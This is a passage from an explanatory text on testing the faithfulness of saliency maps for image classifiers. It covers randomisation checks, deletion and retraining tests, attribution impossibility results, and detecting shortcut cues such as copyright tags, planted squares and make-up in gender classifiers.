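although the ranking has reversed. Maps with only positive scores and little contrast will nearly always look similar by this measure.

### What a pass is worth

A method whose maps don't depend on the weights cannot reveal what a network has learned. But maps can depend on the weights and still be wrong. Suppose a programming error turns every Grad-CAM map upside down. Randomising the weights would change these maps as much as it changes correct ones, so the method would pass the randomisation test even though its maps show the influence of the eyes near the mouth.

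The canonical saliency maps that pointed to the eye corners passed the test. John and colleagues randomised the last one, two, three and four layers of a VGG-16 face network, apparently the one that recognises people and not the gender classifier, and compared the aggregate maps only by visual inspection. An occlusion method was almost certain to pass, because a network with random weights in its last layer usually has close to zero confidence in the correct person, and covering part of the face cannot lower it much further. Passing rules out a map that merely traces facial features, but it is weak evidence that the model relies on the eye corners.

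A saliency method can also fail this test even when its maps are correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that the standard test pictures contain a single object in the centre. A trained network should respond to that object, and a random one may too, because nothing else is there. Similar maps would then be correct for both networks.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks without this problem. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the second task it marked only the photograph that determined the label. They concluded that its earlier failure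 may have come from the choice of pictures. They also worried that the test, done carefully, may be too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones. Cropped portraits, like the pictures in the original test, show one centred object, so similar maps for a trained and a random face network would not necessarily discredit a method.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, also objected that the test gives noisy maps high scores. A map of random dots, redrawn each time, looks nothing like the previous one, so it gets a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well on the test.

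The other objection concerns the order of randomisation. After the upper layers have become random, the network is

$$f(x)=g(\phi(x)),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers, which are still trained, and $g$ for the random layers above them. If $\phi$ does not respond to a plain grey backdrop, the output cannot depend on the backdrop either, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map should therefore be dark there both before and after randomisation, and some similarity between the two maps is correct. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which did poorly on the randomisation test, clearly beat gradient maps when the team covered parts of the picture and measured the effect. They advise against using randomisation alone to choose or reject a method. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) follows this advice and treats the test as one diagnostic among several.

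### Deleting what the map marks

Covering parts of the picture tests a map's ranking more directly. In a deletion test, the software covers the highest-scored pixels first, then the next highest, and records the network's confidence at each step. An insertion test starts from an empty picture and reveals the highest-scored pixels first. If $Q$ is the set of fractions to cover, the two scores are

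$$D=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} f(x\text{ without its top } q),\qquad I=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} f(x\text{ without its bottom } q).$$

A good map has a low $D$ and a high $I$. Suppose that covering the 25%, 50% and 75% of a portrait's pixels that the map ranks highest lowers the confidence in "female" to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so that $D\approx 0.33$. If covering the same shares of pixels at random gives 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, $D$ is 0.60, so the pixels the map ranks highest matter more to the classifier than random ones. The darkening test that John and colleagues used is a one-step version of deletion.

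As with occlusion maps, some of the fall in confidence may come from the holes themselves and not from the loss of what they cover. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still present, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

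The colour used to fill deleted patches also matters. Poolpol and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. Unlike convolutional networks, vision transformers allow attention masking, which leaves a patch out of the computation entirely, so nothing has to replace it. The table compares attention masking with three ways of filling the patch. It gives deletion scores for three of the seven saliency methods and for random deletion, and lower scores are better.

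| Map | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines the transformer's attention weights across its layers with gradients. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over each feature map.

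With black patches, the best map scored only 0.009 better than random deletion, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the same maps beat random deletion by 0.095 to 0.176. The team's "black" was far below any value in the scans, and a few such patches probably disrupted the network wherever they were. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. The table supports this for the weaker methods, but Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout share the top two places in every column, and their confidence intervals overlap. The network classified only 57% of the 116 test scans correctly. A map can be faithful to a poor network, so this doesn't invalidate the comparison, but stronger networks may give different rankings.

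Whether a map is specific to one label affects the scores just as much. Grad-CAM normally makes a map for one label, and a deletion test measures the confidence in one label. When the team averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three labels, its deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the score for random deletion. Methods based on attention alone don't distinguish between labels, so comparing them directly with Grad-CAM puts them at a disadvantage. The Grad-CAM maps that Serianni and colleagues made for the Male label highlight support for either answer, so they would probably have the same disadvantage in this test.

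### High scores by another route

A partly covered picture can also produce the right output for the wrong reason. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. Suppose a gender classifier outputs "female" for a portrait because units in a late layer respond to eye make-up. With most of the portrait covered, the visible patches might activate units for long hair instead, and the classifier would again output "female". An insertion test would count this as a success for the map, although hair played no part in the original output.

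One method, built to test how far the insertion score can be pushed, searches for the map with the best possible score. It beat all the other methods on this measure, but its maps were fragmented and noisy. The search could even produce the desired label from an entirely black picture.

They then tested whether the high scores depended on the original computation. For each complete picture, they switched off units in a late layer one after another, always choosing the one that lowered the confidence most, until the confidence had fallen to half or less. They repeated the insertion test with those units off and calculated

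$$\rho=\frac{I_{\text{units off}}}{I_{\text{all units on}}}.$$

If the insertion score falls from 0.60 to 0.48, $\rho$ is 0.80. For the convolutional networks, the maps from the search had a $\rho$ of about 0.79 to 0.82. About four fifths of the score therefore remained after a change that at least halved the confidence on the complete picture, so most of the score must have come through other units.

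Zhang and McMillan also propose a remedy, ClipGrad, which blocks any change to the mask during the search that would push a unit's activity further from its value on the complete picture. The resulting maps were more coherent and depended more on the original units, but had somewhat lower insertion scores. The extreme case came from a method designed to exploit the test, which ordinary saliency methods are not. Still, researchers who choose the method with the highest insertion score may unknowingly be selecting for rerouting. John and colleagues covered one small patch at a time, which leaves nearly the whole face intact and gives the network less opportunity to switch to other cues.

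### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed to remove the unfamiliar pictures from the test altogether. Their procedure, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", has four steps:

1. Make a saliency map of every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-scored pixels in each picture, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training pictures.
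4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test pictures.

The new network is trained on images with pixels already deleted, so a loss of accuracy means that the deleted pixels held information that the remaining ones don't. The team trained five networks for each saliency method and level of deletion, on pictures of everyday objects, birds and food.

They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, so the 12 useless features were deleted first. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, but when they retrained the model, it didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

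On real pictures, gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random deletion, and usually did worse. Two methods did much better. Both make 15 maps of the same picture, with a little noise added each time, and combine them. One averages the squared scores, and the other calculates how much the scores vary.

These results are less damaging than they look, because ROAR favours maps that highlight clustered pixels. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted half the pixels in bird photographs without using a network to choose them. A retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 28.2% when they formed a single random rectangle. A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but a rectangle may hide the whole bird.

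The team then blurred existing saliency maps, which makes the deleted areas more compact. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. It still improved scores in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a variant meant to avoid some of ROAR's side effects. The two methods that did well in Hooker and colleagues' tests tended to delete whole objects, so the same bias may explain part of their success.

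*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the location of the removed pixels can also reveal the label. If a method marks the lips on pictures of women and the forehead on pictures of men, a retrained gender classifier can infer the label from where the hole is. Its accuracy then stays high, and the method scores badly even though its maps may be right.

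A more basic limitation of ROAR is that it tests a retrained network instead of the one the map describes. A fixed map that marks the eyes and mouth on every portrait would score well even for a network that relied entirely on hair, because deleting those areas would probably lower the accuracy of any retrained gender classifier. ROAR measures how much information the marked pixels hold about the label, as did the iris experiments that retrained networks on masked images. Deletion without retraining does test the original network, but on images unlike its training data, a problem that ROAR avoids by retraining.

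### Two cues that can replace each other

Covering part of a face, even perfectly realistically, can also fail to show that a classifier uses that part. Suppose a gender classifier uses only make-up, and its confidence in "female" is 0.95 if eye make-up or lipstick is visible and 0.40 if neither is. If a photograph shows a woman wearing both, covering only her eyes or only her mouth leaves the confidence at 0.95.

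| Covered | Confidence in "female" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | – |
| Eye make-up | 0.95 | 0 |
| Lipstick | 0.95 | 0 |
| Eye make-up and lipstick | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Any other part of the face | 0.95 | 0 |

Make-up is the only thing that affects this network, yet an occlusion map made by covering one area at a time is blank. A gradient map would also be blank, because a slightly lighter shade of lipstick doesn't change the output. ROAR has the same difficulty. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a cue has been deleted, so they test several levels of deletion.

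Covering several areas at once would reveal that the classifier relies on make-up, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If make-up on either eye or the mouth is enough by itself to keep the classifier confident, its confidence falls only when all three are covered. A 7 by 7 grid of patches has 49 single patches, 1,176 pairs and 18,424 sets of three.

Revealing one area at a time takes much less computation. If the face starts covered, revealing either cue raises the confidence from 0.40 to 0.95, so both would be bright on the map. But this method fails for a network that responds only when both cues are visible, because revealing either one alone would not change the confidence.

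The example shows a limit on what a one-patch map can reveal about a real classifier. On the map by John and colleagues, the bright eye corners are evidence that the classifier depends on something there, unless the black patch itself caused the effect. The dim mouth is much weaker evidence that the classifier ignores lipstick, because most women in CelebA who wear either lipstick or eye make-up probably wear both.

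### What a share of the score leaves open

SHAP, a widely used method from game theory, avoids the blank map by averaging what each cue adds over every order in which the cues could appear. Whichever of eye make-up and lipstick comes first adds 0.55, and the other then adds nothing. Each cue therefore gets $(0.55+0)/2=0.275$, and the two shares add up to the whole difference of 0.55.

But a share of 0.275 for lipstick does not mean that removing the lipstick would lower the confidence by 0.275, or at all. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proves that this gap between scores and behaviour is a general one. The theorem covers every method with two properties. A method is complete if its scores for an input $x$ add up to the difference between the output for $x$ and the average output for some baseline, such as a black picture or the training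 set:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}\,[f(X)]$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and $X$ is drawn from the baseline. A method is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each score depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Occlusion maps are not complete, since the scores in the table above add up to 0 instead of 0.55. The theorem therefore does not apply to the eye-corner map. It doesn't apply to plain gradients either.

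The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary over some range around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain every function that behaves in a given way inside that range and is piecewise linear outside it. Reasonably large neural networks satisfy the second assumption. Linear models don't, and the methods give the right answer for them.

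The question is how the output would change if someone changed the feature within the range. For example, would darker eyeliner raise the confidence in "female" or lower it, or would it make no difference? Suppose that a user tries to tell two such behaviours apart with any rule based on the scores. Sensitivity is the rule's chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its chance of correctly reporting that it is absent, each for the network on which the rule does worst. Under the assumptions,

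$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule can guarantee to do better than guessing.

To see why, suppose a network's only input is the darkness of the eyeliner, from 0 for none to 1 for black, with 0 as the baseline and 0.8 in the photograph. One network's confidence in "female" rises steadily from 0.40 at 0 to 0.90 at 0.8. Another's rises from 0.40 at 0 to 0.90 at 0.3, then stays level. By completeness, the score is $0.90-0.40=0.50$ for both. Yet lightening the eyeliner from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the first network's confidence to about 0.84 and leaves the second's unchanged. The proof similarly relies on the fact that, whatever a network does near the photograph, one can choose its behaviour further away to produce any desired score.

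The plain gradient does distinguish these two networks, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always shows how the output responds to small enough changes. But it can miss the effect of a larger change. It is zero for the second network, even though removing the eyeliner completely would lower the output by 0.50.

The theorem concerns only complete and linear methods and one kind of question. It also requires a rule that works for every network in the class, including strange ones that training might never produce. Sarpong and Commey describe it too broadly, as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

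Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, including ones for digits, clothing and small colour photographs. For each of 20 images, they used saliency methods to predict whether the output was sensitive to certain pixels and whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing on nearly all the tasks. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, such as credit applications, but not on images. A single pixel rarely matters much in a photograph, so the experiments don't show how well the methods would do for a whole feature such as a painted mouth, although the theorem extends to groups of pixels.

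### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network on inputs that answer it. Suppose that the question is whether any change to a feature within a distance $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$. If the output never changes faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, then trying $n$ random values detects such a dependence with a probability of at least

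$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

and never reports one that doesn't exist. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five tries give $1-0.6^5\approx 92\%$. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. They present this as a method that is guaranteed to work, not as an efficient one, and note that faster methods based on covering parts of a picture still lack such guarantees.

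Answering a question about eye make-up takes much less computation, because it concerns one realistic change rather than every possible setting of the pixels. The test takes two runs per person, one on a photograph with the make-up and one on a photograph without it, so testing the 143 women in the iris dataset who appear both with and without mascara would take 286 runs. If the photographs included the whole face, covering the lips in both pictures of a pair would also show whether lipstick had been hiding the effect of the eye make-up.

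## Finding a shortcut that nobody suspected

Comparing photographs with and without eye make-up helps only if somebody already suspects that the classifier relies on it. Saliency maps can also reveal cues that nobody had thought of. In the best-known example, they revealed that an image classifier recognised some horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*).

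### A copyright tag on pictures of horses

The team compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns in different areas of the image and applies a linear rule to the result. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older design, so no problem was visible from the scores.

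The LRP maps revealed the shortcut. The horse and rider were bright on the network's maps, but some of the Fisher vector classifier's maps were brightest in the lower left corner, where the team found a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag, and the tagged pictures came from the same online horse photography collection. Researchers had used the dataset as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

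The team then removed the tag from a picture of a horse. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When the team added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. The map helped the team choose what to edit, but the edits are much stronger evidence that the classifier relied on the tag.

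The map made the tag easy to identify because that corner of the picture, unlike the area around an eye, contained nothing else of interest.

Researchers call this kind of behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see their faces.

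### Sorting thousands of maps

Few people would look through thousands of maps one at a time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort them into groups. It makes an LRP map of every image in a class and shrinks each map to a small grid, usually 20 by 20. It then links each map to the few maps most similar to it. If $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between maps $i$ and $j$, the method calculates

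$$L=D-W,\qquad D_{ii}=\sum_j W_{ij},$$

and finds the eigenvalues of $L$ (in practice, of a rescaled version). The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them.

If four maps form two linked pairs, with a strength of 1 for each link, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The two zeros show that there are two groups. Adding a weak link of strength 0.1 between the pairs changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.095, 2 and about 2.1. Only one is exactly zero, but the large jump after the second value still indicates two groups. SpRAy looks for such jumps, and a person then inspects the groups.

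SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. Maps in one group highlighted the horse and rider, and maps in another highlighted hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. The remaining two groups highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The tag probably produced two groups because SpRAy compares maps by position, and the tag ends up in a different place when pictures of different shapes are shrunk to the same grid. Sorting the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged pictures in this way.

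SpRAy also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps of all 20 classes by hand. The neural network needed square images, so the software padded each photograph to a square by repeating the pixels at its edges. For aeroplanes, this often produced plain blue strips at the top and bottom. One group of aeroplane maps was bright along those strips.

To check, the team filled the strips in other ways. Every alternative lowered the network's average score for "aeroplane", and random noise lowered it most. On photographs of other objects, plain sky-blue strips raised the "aeroplane" score. The aeroplane itself was still the network's main cue, but the strips also affected the score, although they were not part of the original photographs.

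SpRAy does not name the cue that the maps in a group share, and it may group maps by something unimportant. In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with groups of very unequal size. But they knew of no broadly suitable alternative for labelling such groups, except doing it by hand.

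### Planting a cue to see who finds it

Published discoveries such as the horse tag cannot show how often saliency maps miss a shortcut, because a shortcut that nobody finds goes unpublished. Planting a cue in the training data solves this problem. Sarridis and colleagues did so with lipstick and glasses, but they knew which region to check. A harder test is whether people notice the cue without being told about it.

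In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, after pasting all the birds onto sky and all the dogs onto bamboo forest. When they showed the network the backgrounds alone, it gave 97% of them the label of the animal they had been paired with, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

They made maps with 15 saliency methods and compared each with an ideal map that was bright on the whole background and dark on the animal. They measured how alike the maps looked using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps and almost 0 for unrelated random ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two scored below 0.08, although they are closely related to the two methods that did best when Hooker and colleagues deleted pixels and retrained the model.

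All 15 methods scored well against a second ideal map, from 0.78 to 0.98. But the team had weighted that ideal map by each method's own map of the empty background, so a high score mainly shows that adding an animal did not change the map of the background much.

The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the classifier's labels and saliency maps, and said, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

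| Maps shown | Normal classifier | Classifier that relied on backgrounds | Classifier trained on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, people rated the background-reliant classifier well below the normal one, though some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, the two classifiers had the same median rating. Most participants noticed that the maps of the background-reliant classifier did not highlight the part they expected, but many did not treat this as a reason to reject it. Participants rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, mostly because its answers were visibly wrong. People see no such errors when a classifier uses a shortcut that gives the right answer on the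 pictures shown.

### Tags, stripes and blur

In a later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted both obvious and subtle cues in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The network had to estimate the stage of bone development from the hand X-rays. The planted cue was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared with only one class.

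To make sure that each network had learned its cue, they added the cue to test images that did not already have the associated label, and calculated

$$\text{spurious score}=P(\text{label becomes } j \text{ after adding the cue}\mid \text{label was not } j),$$

where $j$ is the class that had the cue in training. If 90 of 100 X-rays changed to "before puberty" when the team pasted in the tag, the score would be 0.90. They called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. This avoids an uncertainty in the experiments with planted lipstick and glasses, where the classifier might never have used the cue.

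The table compares four saliency methods on the hand X-rays, again using structural similarity. The two middle columns compare maps of tagged X-rays with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The last column compares the two networks' maps of X-rays without a tag. As a rule of thumb, the team treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Network that used the tag | Normal network | The two networks, no tag present |
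|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The maps marked the tag when the network used it, but they also partly matched the ideal map when the network ignored the tag, so a bright tag did not prove that the network used it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of the normal network matched the ideal map better than those of the network that used the tag (0.76 compared with 0.71). Some of this may come from the measure, since two mostly dark maps can score as similar even if their few bright pixels are in different places.

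The last column matters most for someone who does not know about the tag and has only untagged X-rays. With guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps looked much the same. With the other three methods, the maps were only weakly similar, which shows that the networks differed but does not point to a hospital tag. A person auditing one network would also usually have no normal network to compare it with.

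*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more optimistic view, arguing in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" at detecting unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation detect them. The two studies need not conflict, because software might measure a difference between two models' explanations that would mean nothing to a person looking at one of them.

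The blurred background was much harder to detect than the tag or stripes. All four saliency methods performed poorly on it, even when the researchers knew about the blur and examined images that contained it. Blur changes how sharp the background is without adding an object, and a saliency map cannot show sharpness. At most, the map could highlight the background, which a viewer might easily interpret as reliance on the scenery.

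Adebayo and colleagues also tested two explanation methods that are not saliency maps. One of them, TCAV, uses example pictures supplied by the user to estimate the direction in the network's features that corresponds to a concept, such as stripes. It then measures how often a small step in that direction would raise the score for a class. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them among the concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. It did not reliably detect the blur. When the researchers tested only legitimate medical concepts, the results for normal and spurious networks were too similar to show that anything was wrong.

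The other explanation ranks the training images by their estimated influence on the network's error for a given test image. If the test image had the planted cue, more of the top-ranked training images had it too. Finding the cue this way again requires choosing a test image that has it.

### Warned and unwarned testers

The 2022 study included a larger experiment in which 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. A random half were told before rating it that the classifier might rely on spurious cues. These are the median ratings.

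| Explanation shown | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Spurious classifier, no warning | Spurious classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious classifier. TCAV may have an advantage because its output is labeled with a concept, while people who see a saliency map have to work out what the bright area means.

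When people had no warning, the saliency maps still made them less confident in the spurious classifier, but not enough to reject it. Its median rating was 3 with a map and 4 with no explanation, while the normal classifier's median was 4 in both cases. The influential training images did not help people tell the two classifiers apart.

The researchers who found the eye-corner pattern had an advantage over most of these participants because they had trained the classifier, knew that its training photographs showed celebrities, and could test their explanation with new photographs.

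### Tracing a prediction to the training images

A saliency map of a test image is also limited because the cue responsible for an error may not be in that image. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows and added a red square to the lower right corner of the training pictures of sheep. The network often labelled test pictures of sheep without the square as cows. On one such picture, the Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep, and nothing on it suggested a red square.

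They therefore traced the prediction back to the training images. Let $g_{\text{test}}$ be the gradient of the network's error on the test image with respect to its weights, and $g_{\text{train}}$ the same for a training image. Their influence score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$S=\frac{g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{test}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{test}}\rVert}$$

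In a network with only two weights, gradients of $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ give $S=24/25=0.96$. A training step that lowers the error on one image would then lower it on the other too. With gradients of $(3,4)$ and $(-4,-3)$, $S$ is −0.96, and a step that lowers the error on the training image would raise it on the test image.

The gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image gives a saliency map, which marks the pixels that make the image influential for this test image. In the sheep experiment, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square.

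To test these maps more generally, Bacha and George kept only the highest-scored pixels of a training image, replaced the rest with the average colour and trained the network on the altered image for one more step. Training on the top 20% of pixels lowered the error on the test image by 0.08 on average, while training on a random 20% raised it by 0.08. The advantage was clear when they kept between 10% and 60% of the pixels.

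They also varied the share of dog pictures with a coloured square and tested the network on ships with the same square. As the share rose, the network mislabelled more of these ships, and more of the brightest pixels on the influential training images fell inside the square. But these test images contained the square, so an ordinary saliency map might have found it too. The sheep example is the main evidence that tracing can find a cue missing from the test image.

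The method also needs the training images and the network's weights, so it can't be used on most commercial services. If a CelebA-trained gender classifier mislabelled a woman without make-up, the method could retrieve the training portraits that contributed to the error. If their eye corners were bright, it would still be unclear whether make-up, lashes or contrast was responsible.

### A white square on cars

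A saliency map can sometimes mark the place where a missing cue would have been. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook written largely by an AI model and accompanied by code, trained a small network to tell cats from cars. Every training picture of a car had a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner. The network was 98.0% accurate on test images when the cars had the square and 63.0% accurate when they did not. A network trained without the square was 83.5% accurate when the test cars had it and 86.5% accurate when they did not.

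Birchfield then counted how often the brightest point of a saliency map fell inside the area of the square.

| Network | Test images | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | With the square | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | With the square | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | Without the square | 56% | 92% |

The pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, so a randomly chosen pixel would fall inside the area about 2% of the time ($25/1024$). Both methods did far better than chance for the network that used the square, and neither gave a false alarm for the other network.

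Birchfield attributes the difference on clean images to noise. The brightest point on a gradient map is a single pixel, so one stray bright pixel elsewhere can move it. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each whole feature map, which smooths out much of this noise.

That does not fully explain how Grad-CAM could highlight an empty corner. A feature that responds only to a white square is zero in a corner without one, so it adds nothing to the map there. Some other feature must have been active. The network may have learned to treat an ordinary corner as evidence for "cat", much as the bridge of the nose can be evidence that someone is not wearing glasses.

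This may also be why Grad-CAM succeeded here but not with the sheep. The sheep network had already learned about objects from ImageNet and may have had no feature for an empty corner, whereas the small network learned everything from 600 pictures. The sheep result comes from a single published image, so it does not show how often Grad-CAM would fail. Even when the map is right, someone who did not know about the white square would see only that the map highlighted an ordinary corner of the picture.

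### Several patterns in one dataset

A dataset can contain more than one shortcut, and an aggregate map may blur them together. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) address this in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* by extending OSCAR, which compares the maps of a suspect network with those of a gender network and a less biased baseline. OSCAR combines the rankings from all images before comparing the networks, whereas the new method compares them on each image separately and then groups the results.

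For each image, it ranks the blocks of the three maps by brightness, as OSCAR does. It removes whatever the baseline's ranks can predict from the ranks of the other two networks, and standardises what is left. If $z_{1,i}$ and $z_{2,i}$ are the remaining values for block $i$, that block contributes

$$c_i=z_{1,i}\,z_{2,i}$$

to the partial correlation. The blocks with positive contributions form a "shortcut map". A similar calculation with the baseline and gender networks swapped gives a "task map" of the areas that the suspect network shares with the baseline. The method then finds patterns that recur across these pairs of maps, and one image can belong partly to several of them.

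A block on a shortcut map can be bright even if the network does not rely on it. The block contributes 2.25 if both values are 1.5, but also if both are −1.5, which means that both networks ranked it lower than expected. Achara and colleagues warn against treating these maps as proof of what causes a prediction.

On CelebA, the networks had to recognise blond hair, with gender as the shortcut. The task maps were brightest around the hair, and the shortcut maps were brighter towards the bottom of the picture, which is mostly clothing and background. In one pattern from a vision transformer, nine of the ten most typical images showed men and eight showed blond people. The network mislabelled nine of the ten, compared with an error rate of about 13% on the whole test set. The team chose to show this pattern because its error rate was high, so it is an extreme case.

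A fairer test used half of the test images to estimate how risky each pattern was, then ranked the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of images contained well over 20% of the errors for all five datasets and both types of network. This ranking could help an auditor decide which images to inspect first, though anyone with hair and gender labels could use those to select the images of blond men instead.

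Covering parts of the pictures gave weaker support for the shortcut maps. For a ResNet-50 on CelebA, accuracy differed by 27.6 percentage points between the best and worst subgroups. Covering the brightest areas of the task map widened this gap by 42.2 points, and covering random areas widened it by 10.9. Covering the brightest areas of the shortcut map widened it by 1.2 points, although removing a shortcut should narrow it. The network may have found the same gender information elsewhere in the picture or made little use of those areas.

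Adjusting the features inside the network worked better. When the team turned down the shortcut areas and turned up the task areas, the gap narrowed by 7.7 points for the ResNet-50 and 4.0 for the transformer. These are averages over four training runs each, with standard deviations of 5.0 and 4.4, so the benefit varied a great deal. Because the team made both changes together, part of the improvement may come from strengthening the evidence from the hair rather than from weakening the shortcut.

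In images of tissue samples and skin lesions, the shortcut was where the image came from, and turning down the shortcut areas alone did not reliably narrow the gap. Differences in staining, colour calibration or resolution can affect the whole image, so there may be no single area to turn down.

Like OSCAR, the method cannot find an attribute that nobody has named. Once someone has chosen gender, it can show that gender affects the output in an unexpected way, such as through clothing. Achara and colleagues suggest using other methods to look for groups of images with many errors, then testing one at a time the attributes those groups have in common.

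### Visible and diffuse cues in face photographs

Eye make-up resembles the hospital tag more than the blurred background. It is small, visible, and in nearly the same place on every aligned face. Chen and colleagues tested a commercial gender classifier on men in full make-up, and it changed its label for 39 of the 41 pictures it had labelled male. By the 2022 definition, that would be a spurious score of about 0.95. The score covers foundation and lipstick as well as eye make-up, but it is direct evidence that the classifier responds to make-up, which no map of one unedited photograph can provide.

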